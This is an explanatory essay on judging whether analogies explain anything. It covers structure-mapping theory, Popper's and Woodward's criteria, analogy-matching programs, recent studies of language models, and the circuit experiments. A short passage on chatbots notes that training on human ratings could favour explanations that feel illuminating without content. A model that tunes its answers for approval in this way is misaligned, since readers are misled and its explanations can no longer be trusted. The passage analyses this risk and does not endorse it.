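# How to Judge Whether an AI-Generated Analogy Explains Anything

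## What an analogy claims, and what makes it explanatory

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, to draw attention to how they are alike. Teachers explain electric current by comparing it with flowing water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes English judges who extended a ruling about contaminated ginger beer to a badly repaired lift, and nineteenth-century physicists who studied the light from atoms as if atoms were tuning forks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain things by analogy, readily and fluently. An analogy can make readers feel that they understand a hard subject, whether or not they have learned anything about it. To tell whether they have, we need a vocabulary for what an analogy claims, which comes mostly from cognitive science, and a standard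 for what counts as explaining, which comes from the philosophy of science.

### Source, target and mapping

"The hydrogen atom is like the solar system" is a standard example of an analogy, and goes back to the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The familiar thing, the solar system, is the source (some psychologists write "base"). The less familiar thing, the atom, is the target. The mapping is the list of matching parts, which pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron.

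What a speaker claims about the atom depends not only on the mapping but also on which facts about the solar system carry over. Most do not. For example, people don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow or, as the psychologist Dedre Gentner remarked in *Are Scientific Analogies Metaphors?* (1981), that it has a mass of 10³⁰ kilograms. Colour and absolute mass are attributes, which describe a single object. A relation links two or more objects, as when the sun attracts the planet or the planet revolves around the sun. Gentner proposed that people who interpret an analogy try to keep the relations and discard the attributes. They would therefore discard the sun's absolute mass but apply the relation "more massive than" to the nucleus and electron, as it applies to the sun and planet.

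Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is hotter than its planets, yet no one infers that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that whether a relation carries over depends on how it connects to other relations. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, and if the attraction between them weakened, the distance would grow. Mass, force, distance and motion constrain one another, but temperature is not part of this system. Gentner calls this interdependence systematicity, and it is a central idea in structure-mapping theory, her account of how people interpret analogies.

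Things can also look alike without sharing any such arrangement. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which look similar but work quite differently. Surface similarity of this kind, a likeness in objects, wording or topic, explains little.

A candidate inference is a statement about the target made by carrying over something known about the source. Gentner and Smith illustrate this by comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. The tap corresponds to emissions, the drain to the processes that remove the gas, and the water level to the amount in the air. The water level falls only if water drains out faster than it flows in, so the candidate inference is that the amount of carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions.

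The statement is called a "candidate" because someone still has to check it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have inhabitants. A source and target always differ in some way, and the known differences are called the negative analogy. For instance, the water level in a bathtub responds to the tap within minutes, but carbon dioxide levels take decades to respond to a change in emissions.

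### Explanatory content

Suppose a reader expects any cut in emissions to lower the level of carbon dioxide. The bathtub analogy should lead that reader to expect the level to keep rising after a cut, though more slowly, as long as emissions exceed removal. The analogy changes this reader's prediction but wouldn't change any of a climate scientist's.

The explanatory content of an analogy is the set of predictions about the target that it commits its user to and that the user would not have made without it. A prediction here is any statement about the target that could turn out to be false, including a statement about what would happen if something changed. A prediction doesn't count if the user can quietly drop it when it fails, or if the user already knew it was true.

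The emphasis on commitment comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) contrasted theories he had encountered as a student in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. No such test could refute the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian could cite repression in the first man and sublimation in the second. Admirers saw this constant fit as the great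 strength of both theories. Popper came to see it as their weakness, because he thought a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids, the better.

Popper wanted to separate science from pseudo-science, but the same logic applies to judging a comparison in a textbook. A prediction that the carbon dioxide level will rise rules out a fall or no change, while comparing the climate to a tightrope walker rules out nothing until the explainer adds what would count as falling off. Popper also wanted investigators to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. This precaution matters at least as much for analogies, because an explainer who already knows the outcome can usually find a reading of the comparison that fits it.

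The demand for something new has a precedent in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), which describes testing a theory on predictions that do not follow from the currently accepted theory, especially those that the accepted theory contradicts. For an analogy, the reader's earlier beliefs take the place of the accepted theory.

A claim can rule out outcomes without explaining them. From the length of a flagpole's shadow and the position of the sun, an observer can calculate the height of the pole, but few people would say that the shadow explains the height. The philosopher James Woodward's criterion deals with such cases. On his view, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the thing to be explained would have changed if something else had changed. The shadow fails this test because lengthening it would not change the flagpole. The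 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* works through the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field's strength is E = λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a physical constant. A physicist who derives this formula from Coulomb's law, the general law of force between charges, can also calculate the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a plane. The colour of the wire does not belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

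Hitchcock and Woodward write that explanatory generalizations show what the thing to be explained "depends upon". A proposed explanation that answers no questions about what the thing depends on explains nothing, and a deeper explanation answers more of these questions than a shallower one. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper because it also gives the speed the body would have if the earth were heavier or the body started from much higher up.

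By Woodward's criterion, predictions about what would happen if something changed should count most in judging an analogy. "She's a giraffe", one of Gentner's examples of a metaphor that transfers an attribute, supports the prediction that the woman is tall but gives no hint of what her height depends on. The solar-system comparison does better, because a student can use it to work out what would happen to the electron's distance from the nucleus if the attraction weakened.

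### Objections to a predictive definition

Some philosophers would not measure understanding by predictions. Henk de Regt ties it to intelligibility, the value scientists attach to whatever qualities of a theory help them use it. In its review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts that some physicists have relied on theories they could visualise, others on mechanisms or unifying principles, and that no one quality served in every period. De Regt even accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the object casting it.

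This view is closer to a predictive one than it looks. De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and those consequences are predictions. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, says explicitly that understanding consists in the ability to use a theory to predict a system's behaviour. The definition of explanatory content also allows for de Regt's point about context, because it refers to a particular user. For example, a plumber may draw a dozen predictions from a comparison with plumbing, while someone else draws none from it.

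De Regt holds that understanding requires an intelligible theory but not necessarily a true one, which allows for idealised and even fictional models. He also requires explanations to be consistent and fit the evidence, but the reviewer of his book objected that just-so stories, made up afterwards to suit the facts, seem able to meet these requirements. An analogy fitted to a known result is open to the same suspicion, even if the user finds it easy to think with.

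Unificationists hold that understanding consists in recognizing that apparently separate facts follow a single pattern. Analogies are good at producing this recognition. A student who understands how a bathtub fills and drains may see the same pattern of stock and flow in a company's cash. Under the definition, this counts as a gain if the student can then predict when the company will run out of money, but not if the student only has the satisfaction of seeing that several known facts belong together. A convinced unificationist will call that an omission, and has some reason to. The omission is arguably worth accepting when the purpose is to detect empty comparisons, since they can give the same satisfaction.

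Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake argue that Woodward's criterion always favours the most detailed account available, because more detail answers more questions. Applied to analogies, this objection would mean that any technical treatment explains more than an analogy, because an analogy leaves out nearly all the detail. But we judge an analogy's explanatory content by comparing what a reader can predict with it and without it. How it compares with a full theory that the reader cannot follow is a separate question.

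### Explanatory, misleading and hollow analogies

The definition doesn't require the predictions to be true. In her 1981 paper, Gentner rejected the simpler criterion of calling analogies good when they predict correctly and bad when they don't. Good analogies produce both true and false predictions, and people usually have to decide whether an analogy is promising before they can check its predictions. Content and truth therefore need separate judgements, which together allow three verdicts.

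An analogy is explanatory if it makes additional predictions and the ones relevant to the question are true. Newton compared the moon to a ball thrown so hard that it keeps falling without hitting the earth. The comparison explains the orbit and also implies that a slower ball would hit the ground.

A misleading analogy adds false predictions. Physicists who thought of atoms as tuning forks expected the frequencies of the light atoms emit to form the patterns that a vibrating body produces, and searched for them. Quantum theory eventually gave a different explanation. Alchemists compared chemical change to decay and rebirth. They believed that rotting mud produced life, so they expected a black, foul-smelling substance to give rise to a more vital one. Gentner suggests that this long-lived comparison may have held chemistry back.

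A hollow analogy fits any outcome and so changes no prediction. Gentner reports that some chemistry textbooks describe a lonely sodium ion in search of a compatible chloride ion. Attraction between people is familiar, but its rules are unclear, so the student cannot tell what to carry over. Sodium should pair with sodium if like seeks like, but with something else if opposites attract. A student who already knows that table salt is sodium chloride will choose "opposites attract" and feel that the comparison has explained the bond. The same problem arises when a term in the source has several senses, because a defender can answer any challenge by switching senses. Gentner wrote that, among the metaphors current in psychology, such as "mental distance" and "depth of processing", some had led to deep research and others had given only "a kind of spurious feeling of comfort".

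People easily lump misleading and hollow analogies together as bad analogies, but a reviewer has to look for them in different ways. Checking facts will expose a misleading analogy but not a hollow one, which contains no false statement. A writer can repair a misleading analogy by stating where it breaks down, but has to give a hollow one a definite mapping before anyone can say where it breaks down.

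An analogy may also work better for some questions than for others. The solar-system model explains the force that holds a hydrogen atom together reasonably well, but it works less well for heavier atoms. It is misleading about the electron's path, because in modern physics electrons don't orbit the nucleus the way planets orbit the sun.

### Four uses of analogy

"Hollow" is a criticism only when someone offers the analogy as an explanation, and people put analogies to at least three other uses.

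Some analogies illustrate, which means they make vivid something the writer has already stated, or evoke how it looks or feels. In *The Hollow Men*, T. S. Eliot likens dry voices to wind in dry grass and to rats' feet over broken glass. Gentner points out that a reader who insisted on knowing exactly which features of the wind and the rats' feet carry over to the voices would miss the point.

Other analogies suggest ideas. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people proved him right. The analogy gave him a hypothesis worth testing. Darwin claimed little more when he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". Popper also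 thought untestable ideas could be valuable in this way, as myths that later generations turn into testable theories.

People also use analogies to persuade. In 2002, a judge ordered Microsoft to include its rival Sun Microsystems' version of Java with Windows. One critic asked online whether every six-pack of Coke should include a can of Pepsi. A defender of the order replied that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, it would not be free to sell them with only Ford radios and tires. Gentner and Smith cite the exchange to show how a speaker can use an analogy to guide an audience towards particular inferences. Both analogies are easy to follow, but they support opposite conclusions, so the fact that an analogy is easy to follow is not evidence for its conclusion.

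These uses can blend within a single text. A writer may introduce a comparison as an illustration and, a page later, draw a conclusion from it. The comparison then has to meet the standard for explanation or argument, even if the writer first offered it only as an illustration.

### Analogies written by language models

The definition and the verdicts apply to an analogy whoever wrote it, but language models raise some difficulties of their own. A teacher who comes up with a new comparison has usually spent some effort on it, which is weak evidence that the teacher checked it against the subject. A model can produce ten comparisons in a few seconds, all in the same confident prose, so a reader can infer very little from the fact that one exists or reads well.

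A model may also be repeating a stock comparison. Many textbooks compare the atom to a solar system and an electric circuit to water pipes, usually with an explanation of which parts correspond. A model trained on such text could reproduce both the comparison and the explanation without being able to derive anything more from them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, identifies a similar question, whether language models simply find the answers in their training data, as central to the dispute over whether they reason by analogy at all.

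Finally, developers train chatbots partly by having people compare or rate answers, then making the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. If people prefer explanations that feel illuminating, training could favor those explanations whether or not they have any content. A reader's approval would then be a poor check on an explanation, because the model had been trained partly to win that approval.

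## Writing out which parts correspond

A writer can compare two things at length without saying which part of one matches which part of the other. The first step in evaluating an analogy is therefore to list the matching parts in a table, where a reader can check each match separately.

### From a paragraph to a table

Suppose a textbook says, "An atom is like a tiny solar system. The massive sun pulls on the planets and keeps them in orbit, and the massive nucleus pulls on the electrons." An evaluator first lists the objects, then what the writer states or assumes about them. The right-hand column gives Rutherford's picture of the atom, which physicists no longer fully accept.

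| Kind of row | Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Object | sun | nucleus |
| Object | planet | electron |
| Attribute | the sun is yellow | (nothing) |
| Relation | the sun attracts the planet | the nucleus attracts the electron |
| Relation | the planet attracts the sun | the electron attracts the nucleus |
| Relation | the planet revolves around the sun | the electron revolves around the nucleus |
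| Relation | the sun is more massive than the planet | the nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| Relation | the sun is hotter than the planet | (nothing) |
| Relation between relations | the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve | (not stated) |

The last row is the easiest to forget. In Gentner's 1983 notation, an attribute has one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation has two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). The arguments can also be statements. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x colliding with y caused y to strike z. Gentner calls relations between statements higher-order relations. Causation is the most familiar example, and implication is another.

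Calling something "large" implicitly compares it with a standard outside the system, since a large star and a large mouse are each large for their kind. Gentner treats "large" as an attribute for that reason. "Massive" works the same way, so the evaluator should enter the relation "more massive than" instead of matching the textbook's "massive sun" with its "massive nucleus." A nucleus is massive only compared with an electron.

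### The rules of structure mapping

Structure-mapping theory favours connected relations over attributes and also restricts which parts can correspond. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the restrictions with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky."

Once a reader matches the two chases, the chasers must correspond to each other and the animals being chased must too. Fido therefore corresponds to Fluffy, and Fluffy to Squeaky. This restriction, called parallel connectivity, requires matched relations to have matched arguments in the same roles. The second restriction, one-to-one correspondence, allows each object only one counterpart. Fluffy in the first sentence cannot also correspond to Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.

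The next step is to choose among the remaining relations by systematicity, which favours any relation that belongs to a larger connected system. Gentner gives the example of explaining how a warm house loses heat by saying that heat is like water. The listener may know that a vessel of water has a lid on top, and also that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. Both facts could carry over, with the house as the vessel and the roof as the lid, but people prefer the second because a cause ties its parts together. Causal knowledge usually belongs to a larger system, but Gentner wanted the rule to cover analogies in mathematics too, which have no causes.

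Counting the filled rows also shows what kind of comparison a writer has made. If both attributes and relations match, as between our solar system and another one, the two things are literally similar. If only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, the similarity is superficial. If many relations match but few attributes do, the comparison is an analogy.

There is good evidence that people follow these rules, at least roughly. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults tend to mention relations and omit attributes when they interpret an analogy, and judge an analogy sounder when the two sides share a connected system. They also found that researchers, including some who reject other parts of the theory, widely agree on one-to-one correspondence.

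### A program that finds the mapping

In the 1980s the computer scientists Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus worked with Gentner to turn the theory into a program, the structure-mapping engine. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes how the program takes two descriptions, like the two columns above, and looks for the best way to line them up.

The program first makes local matches, pairing every relation in the source with every relation of the same name in the target. "Revolves around" and "more massive than" each have one possible partner. Each of the two attractions in the solar system can match either attraction in the atom, giving four more pairs. "Hotter than" has no partner. Each pair of relations also implies pairs of objects. If the sun's attraction for the planet matches the nucleus's attraction for the electron, then the sun corresponds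 to the nucleus. If it matches the electron's attraction for the nucleus, the sun corresponds to the electron. At this stage the program keeps both possibilities.

Next, it collects the local matches into the largest sets that obey one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. This example has two such sets. One pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and includes four matched relations. The other pairs the sun with the electron and the planet with the nucleus, and includes only the two attractions.

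The program then scores each set, partly by two rules. A match between relations of the same name earns 0.5, and every match passes 80 per cent of its score down to the matches between its arguments, so each matched relation passes 0.4 to each pair of objects. When a match receives support from two places, amounts *a* and *b* combine to 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so support accumulates without exceeding 1.

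| | Sun–nucleus, planet–electron | Sun–electron, planet–nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Matched relations | 4 × 0.5 = 2.00 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Each pair of objects | 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 |
| Total | 3.74 | 2.28 |

The first mapping scores highest, as it should. Suppose the textbook had also said that the nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve. The two causes would match and score 0.5, and they would pass 0.4 down to the matches for attraction and revolution, raising each of those from 0.5 to 0.7. The total would rise to 4.76. Adding an unconnected matched relation instead would raise the total only to 4.34. The scoring favors systematicity without any rule about causes, because a relation that governs other relations adds more than one that stands alone.

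Finally, the program lists candidate inferences by looking for statements in the source that are connected to the mapping but missing from the target. In our table, only the causal row meets both conditions, so the program fills its empty cell with "the nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve". It leaves the "hotter than" row empty because nothing connects that row to the matched relations. The losing mapping would imply that the nucleus revolves around the electron. Falkenhainer and colleagues included a check that discards such an inference because it only swaps the arguments of a statement already in the target.

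An evaluator can do all this by hand for a short analogy. A computer helps with long ones because the number of possible combinations grows very fast. Gentner and Forbus note that the current version uses an approximate search.

A misleading analogy can score as well as an explanatory one. The engine has no built-in knowledge of astronomy or atoms, and Falkenhainer and colleagues leave it to other programs to check whether the candidate inferences are true and relevant to the purpose at hand. The score also grows with the length of the descriptions, so it is better for comparing two readings of one analogy than for comparing different analogies.

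### Gentner's criteria for scientific analogies

In a 1981 paper, Gentner asked what distinguishes a good scientific analogy from a poor one. Her criteria make a useful checklist for a finished table.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Base specificity | How well do people understand the source? |
| Clarity | Is it definite which object goes with which, and what carries over? |
| Richness | How many attributes and relations carry over for each object? |
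| Abstractness | What share of them are higher-order relations? |
| Systematicity | How far does each one constrain the others? |
| Scope | To how many different cases does the analogy validly apply? |
| Validity | Are the statements it implies about the target true? |

Gentner considered clarity essential for prediction. Richness is more deceptive, because a statement can add to it even if it is false or contradicts another statement. She also thought that richness, clarity and scope trade off against one another, because an analogy that supports many statements about many cases usually does so by letting its terms change meaning.

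Gentner tested part of this by asking 20 people to rate 20 scientific and 20 literary comparisons, half of which the experimenters considered good and half poor. The good scientific analogies scored higher than the poor ones for clarity (3.87 against 3.30) and lower for richness (2.42 against 2.92). Across the comparisons, ratings of clarity correlated strongly with ratings of explanatory value (r = 0.77), but ratings of richness did not correlate reliably with them (r = 0.16). Clarity also correlated with literary expressiveness (r = 0.68), which Gentner had not expected. Perhaps people call a comparison clear partly because they like it, which is a reason to check clarity against a table instead of asking for an impression.

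Galileo's defence of a moving earth shows how clear correspondences can strengthen an argument. Opponents argued that if the earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land behind the tower. In Galileo's dialogue, Simplicius agrees that the tower corresponds to the mast of a ship and the earth to the ship, and he expects a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship to land behind the mast. Salviati points out that it lands at the foot of the mast whether the ship moves or not. Because Simplicius has already agreed to each correspondence, he has to accept that the falling stone can't show whether the earth moves.

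Gentner contrasts this with Freud's claim that in unconscious thought faeces, money, gifts, babies and the penis can stand for one another. Because they are interchangeable, an interpreter can switch pairings until something fits. This is one way to get the constant agreement with the facts that made Popper suspicious. Freud meant to describe an illogical process, but Gentner complains that his followers often confused a theory about unclear thinking with an unclear theory.

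### Faults that show up in a table

Suppose a chatbot writes: "A company is like a living body. The chief executive is its brain, making the decisions, and its heart, keeping everything moving. Information flows through the company as blood flows through the vessels, and the offices are the skin it shows to the world. When the flow stops, the body dies, and so does the company." This reads smoothly, but anyone who tries to list its corresponding parts in a table will run into four problems.

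The chief executive has two counterparts, the brain and the heart. If the chief executive falls ill, the company should carry on for a while without new decisions if the counterpart is the brain, but stop at once if it is the heart. Someone defending the analogy can choose whichever counterpart fits what happens. Having two counterparts is harmless only when both have the same relations to everything else. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, for example, any planet can stand for an electron, because Gentner treats all the planets as playing the same part.

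Even in the solar-system analogy, it is easy to miss that a planet's mass corresponds to both the charge and the mass of an electron. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet is F = G*mm*′/*r*², where *m* and *m*′ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electrical force between a nucleus and an electron has the same form, with charges in place of masses, so the planet's mass corresponds to the electron's charge. But mass also determines how strongly a body resists acceleration, and in that role the planet's mass corresponds to the electron's mass. A student who overlooks this might expect the nucleus to pull more strongly on a heavier particle, even though the electrical force doesn't depend on mass.

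The second problem is that "flows" stands for two different relations. Blood that leaves an organ is no longer there, but a manager who passes on information still has it. If more blood goes to the muscles, less is left for the stomach, whereas two departments can read the same report without either getting less information. A program that matches relations by name would match these two anyway. The remedy is to replace the shared word in each column with a description of what happens.

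That description can also become too general. Gentner and Forbus point out that people often match different relations by finding a common core. For example, a dog racing after a cat and a woman repeatedly texting a man are both cases of pursuit. An evaluator can make almost any comparison seem to work this way by using relations as broad as "affects" or "is connected to", but a row filled in with these rules out very little.

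The third problem is an isolated match. The offices correspond to the skin, but the skin has no relation to the brain, the blood or anything else in the table. An evaluator can test for this by deleting the row. If nothing else in the table changes, the row did not contribute to the explanation.

The last problem is a missing cause. When blood stops flowing, a body dies because its cells run out of oxygen. The paragraph names nothing in a company that corresponds to oxygen, so a reader can't work out how long the company would last or which department would fail first. The writer could fix this by saying that the warehouse reorders stock only when it receives sales figures, and that shelves empty within a week without them. That claim may be false, but it is specific enough for a reader to check.

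### Who decides what goes into the table

In 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people do the difficult part before the structure-mapping engine starts. Someone had already described the solar system as a sun and planets joined by attraction and mass, and the atom in the same terms. The three argued that finding the match is easy once a person has picked the relevant facts out of everything known about the two subjects. On this view, the people who wrote the input supplied the insight, which was to see the two things in a way that makes them alike.

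Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built a program called Copycat to work differently. It solves puzzles with strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *mrrjjj* change to? Replacing the last group with the next letter of the alphabet gives *mrrkkk*, but *m*, *r* and *j* are not successive letters. The lengths of the groups do form a sequence, one, two, three, just as *a*, *b* and *c* do, so a more satisfying answer is to lengthen the last group to four, giving *mrrjjjj*. Nobody would think of describing *mrrjjj* as "one, two, three" before comparing it with *abc*. Copycat can reach such descriptions because it builds them while it searches for a match and revises them when the match is poor.

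Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998. They argued that building a description and matching two descriptions are separate processes, even if the mind alternates between them, and that it makes sense to study each. They also pointed out that Copycat's designers had chosen its concepts, which apply only to a tiny world of letters, but the engine had worked on many subjects, sometimes with descriptions that other programs had produced.

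This last point has become stronger over time. According to Gentner and Forbus, researchers wrote most of the engine's early inputs by hand, but for the past two decades other systems have computed most of its inputs. One of these systems, CogSketch, derives relations such as "above" and "inside" from drawings. Using CogSketch, the engine reached the 61st percentile of human scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. But CogSketch's designers decided which kinds of spatial relation it would look for, so under this reply people still make the choice, only earlier.

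In Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard's multiconstraint theory, structure is one of three pressures on a mapping. The others are similarity of meaning, which favours pairing things that resemble each other, and purpose, which favours pairings that matter to the person's goal. Their program, ACME, treats every possible pairing as a unit in a network. Compatible pairings strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other until the network settles on a compromise. One-to-one correspondence is therefore a strong preference that other pressures can sometimes outweigh.

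Gentner and her colleagues also consider purpose, but before or after the matching, so the difference is narrower than it may seem. An example from Falkenhainer and colleagues shows why purpose has to be considered at some point. It compares water flowing from a wide beaker into a narrow vial with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. If the question is what makes the heat flow, the pressure of the water matters and the width of the beaker does not. But if the question is how much heat different objects can hold, the width matters, because it affects how much water a container holds. The same two subjects therefore need different tables for different questions. An evaluator should write the question above the table before filling it in, and not change the question later to suit the rows that match.

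### Language models that extract the structure

Language models can now turn ordinary prose into objects and relations, which neither the early engine nor Copycat could do. Zhang and Lyu (2025), in *Can Language Models Serve as Analogy Annotators?*, guided models through comparing two stories in steps based on structure-mapping theory. The model compared the stories' characters and settings, paired their sentences, and judged whether each pair shared a causal pattern. A fixed rule then converted the answers into one of six labels, such as "true analogy" or "mere appearance".

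Using this method, the four most accurate models correctly labelled between 64 and 71 per cent of pairs from a small set of stories derived from Gentner's research, compared with 63 per cent for people. No model scored above 50 per cent with any of the simpler prompts that Zhang and Lyu tried. Removing the causal step reduced accuracy the most, from 66 to 51 per cent for one model.

One of Zhang and Lyu's examples shows that the old difficulty remains. In the first story, an employee opens an attachment containing malware, which steals personal data. They count the Trojan horse as a true analogy, but not a story about burglars who enter through an unlocked door, because the employee actively let the danger in while the homeowner was merely negligent. But someone who summarised both causes as "carelessness let a thief in" would call them the same. The label depends on how much detail one includes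 when describing the cause, and the theory includes no rule for deciding that.

In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a separate matching program. The model splits each story into events and describes them in more general terms, so "Johnny had too many projects" becomes both "tasks workload" and "struggle". The program then looks for the best one-to-one match between the events of two stories.

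Redescribing the events in general terms raised the score of the system using the model Qwen3-8B from 17 to 46 per cent on questions with four possible answers, where guessing would get 25 per cent right. The same model reached at most 41 per cent when asked to do the matching itself. A second test used longer stories and asked which of two shared a proverb's message with a first story. When the correct story did not resemble the first on the surface, the version that matched events by their general terms scored at most 47 per cent, slightly below chance. The system beat chance on every kind of question in this test only when the model condensed each story into a single phrase, which left no separate events to match. Qwen3-8B is a small model, well behind the best ones of 2026, so these results are better evidence about the method than about what language models can do.

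The errors are instructive because a person filling in a table could make them too. The model changed "neighbor" to "worker" in one story and invented a husband's decision to stay with his wife in another. It described "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which is accurate but leaves out that she was joking to cope with a difficulty. The matching program compares phrases by the similarity of their wording, so it could rate "reward for hard work" as close to "rejection after hard work".

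Such systems resolve Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's complaint that a person has to write the descriptions by hand, but don't fully resolve their deeper complaint, that a good description depends on the comparison. Khojasteh and colleagues describe each story separately, and acknowledge that a description that suits one story on its own may be wrong for matching it to another. They suggest deriving the descriptions from both stories together, which is close to what Copycat did with letters. People also chose the system's levels of description and wrote its prompts. Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without a symbolic system.

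Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, add that language models may produce humanlike answers in quite different ways from people. The difference matters for psychology, but it matters less to someone who only needs a correct table and can check it against the text.

That comparison is essential when a model tabulates an analogy that it wrote itself. A fluent model can easily supply a counterpart for oxygen in the company when asked, and the table will then look better than the paragraph it came from. The evaluator should mark each row as stated in the text, common knowledge about the source, or added during tabulation. Added rows may improve the analogy, but they are not evidence that the original explained anything.

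## Deriving predictions from an analogy and measuring what they add

A good table of correspondences contains candidate inferences, but a reader may never draw them. Someone can say that electricity runs through a wire like a river, but then predict what a circuit will do from a rule learned at school, in which case the analogy adds nothing for that person. To find out what an analogy adds, an evaluator has to derive predictions from it and compare them with the predictions people make without it.

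### Inference or vocabulary

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, contrasted two hypotheses. The generative analogy hypothesis is that people use a familiar system to draw conclusions about an unfamiliar one. The surface terminology hypothesis is that they reach their conclusions in some other way and only borrow words from the familiar system to express them.

Asking people whether they reason with an analogy doesn't settle whether they do. The astronomer Johannes Kepler called analogies "my most trustworthy masters", but people are often wrong about how their own minds work. Their choice of words doesn't settle it either, because a person who says that electricity "flows" will probably also mention "pressure" and "capacity", whether or not they are reasoning about water.

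Gentner and Gentner therefore looked for problems that people could not solve by associating words, and on which two analogies would lead to different mistakes. They chose simple electric circuits because most people know a little about electricity, the right answers are known, and people commonly compare electricity to both flowing water and a moving crowd.

### Four circuits

In the simplest circuit, a battery with voltage V drives a current through a resistor, which limits the current. If the resistor has resistance R, Ohm's law gives the current as V/R. Gentner and Gentner asked what happens when someone adds a second, identical battery or resistor, either in series (one after the other on a single path) or in parallel (side by side on separate branches).

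The voltages of two batteries in series add, so the current is 2V/R. Two batteries in parallel put only V across the resistor, so the current stays at V/R. With two resistors in series, the current passes through both, which makes the total resistance 2R and the current V/(2R). With two resistors in parallel, each has the full voltage across it and carries V/R, so the total current is 2V/R.

Beginners tend to assume that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less. This rule correctly predicts whether current rises or falls in both series circuits, but it is wrong for both parallel ones.

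| Added component | Current | Comparison with water | Comparison with a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | 2V/R | Easy: one tank on top of another doubles the height of the water | Only "more push, more flow" |
| Battery in parallel | V/R | Easy: tanks side by side leave the height unchanged | Hard: no obvious counterpart |
| Resistor in series | V/2R | Easy: two obstacles | Easy: two gates in a row |
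| Resistor in parallel | 2V/R | Hard: still looks like two obstacles | Easy: two gates side by side |

The water comparison helps with batteries because the pressure at the bottom of a tank depends on the height of the water, not the amount. Adding a second tank at the same level makes the water last longer but doesn't raise the pressure. The crowd comparison helps with resistors because people readily think of a resistor as a gate, and a second gate beside the first gives the crowd another way through.

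"Easy" and "hard" describe what people tend to infer from the source, which may differ from how it behaves. Two narrow pipes leading from the same tank carry twice as much water as one, so someone who understands plumbing can use the water analogy to get parallel resistors right. But a crowd queueing through two equal gates in a row may move about as fast as a crowd queueing through one, because the first gate already limits the flow, so a reader who thought about real queues could get resistors in series wrong. An evaluator should derive the predictions that the intended readers would derive, preferably by asking some of them.

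One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed tried both comparisons on the parallel resistors. When thinking of water, the person decided that the split pipe would act as one big pipe "of some obscure description" and that the current would fall. The experimenter then suggested thinking of a crowd instead. The person pictured two gates leading into an arena, saw that "twice as many people can get through", and concluded that the resistance would be half as great.

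### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics circled in a booklet whether the current and voltage in each of the four circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than in the simple circuit. Afterwards they reported, for each problem, whether they had thought of a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. Gentner and Gentner analysed only students who had used one comparison throughout, and they excluded those who had thought of a fluid but did not answer two questions about water correctly. That left seven students who had thought of a fluid and eight who had thought of moving objects.

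As predicted, the fluid thinkers did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd thinkers did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report this interaction as significant at the 5 per cent level, although their F value of 4.53, with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom, is just under the usual cutoff of 4.67. Students also named their comparison only after answering, so some may have chosen the one that suited the answers they had given.

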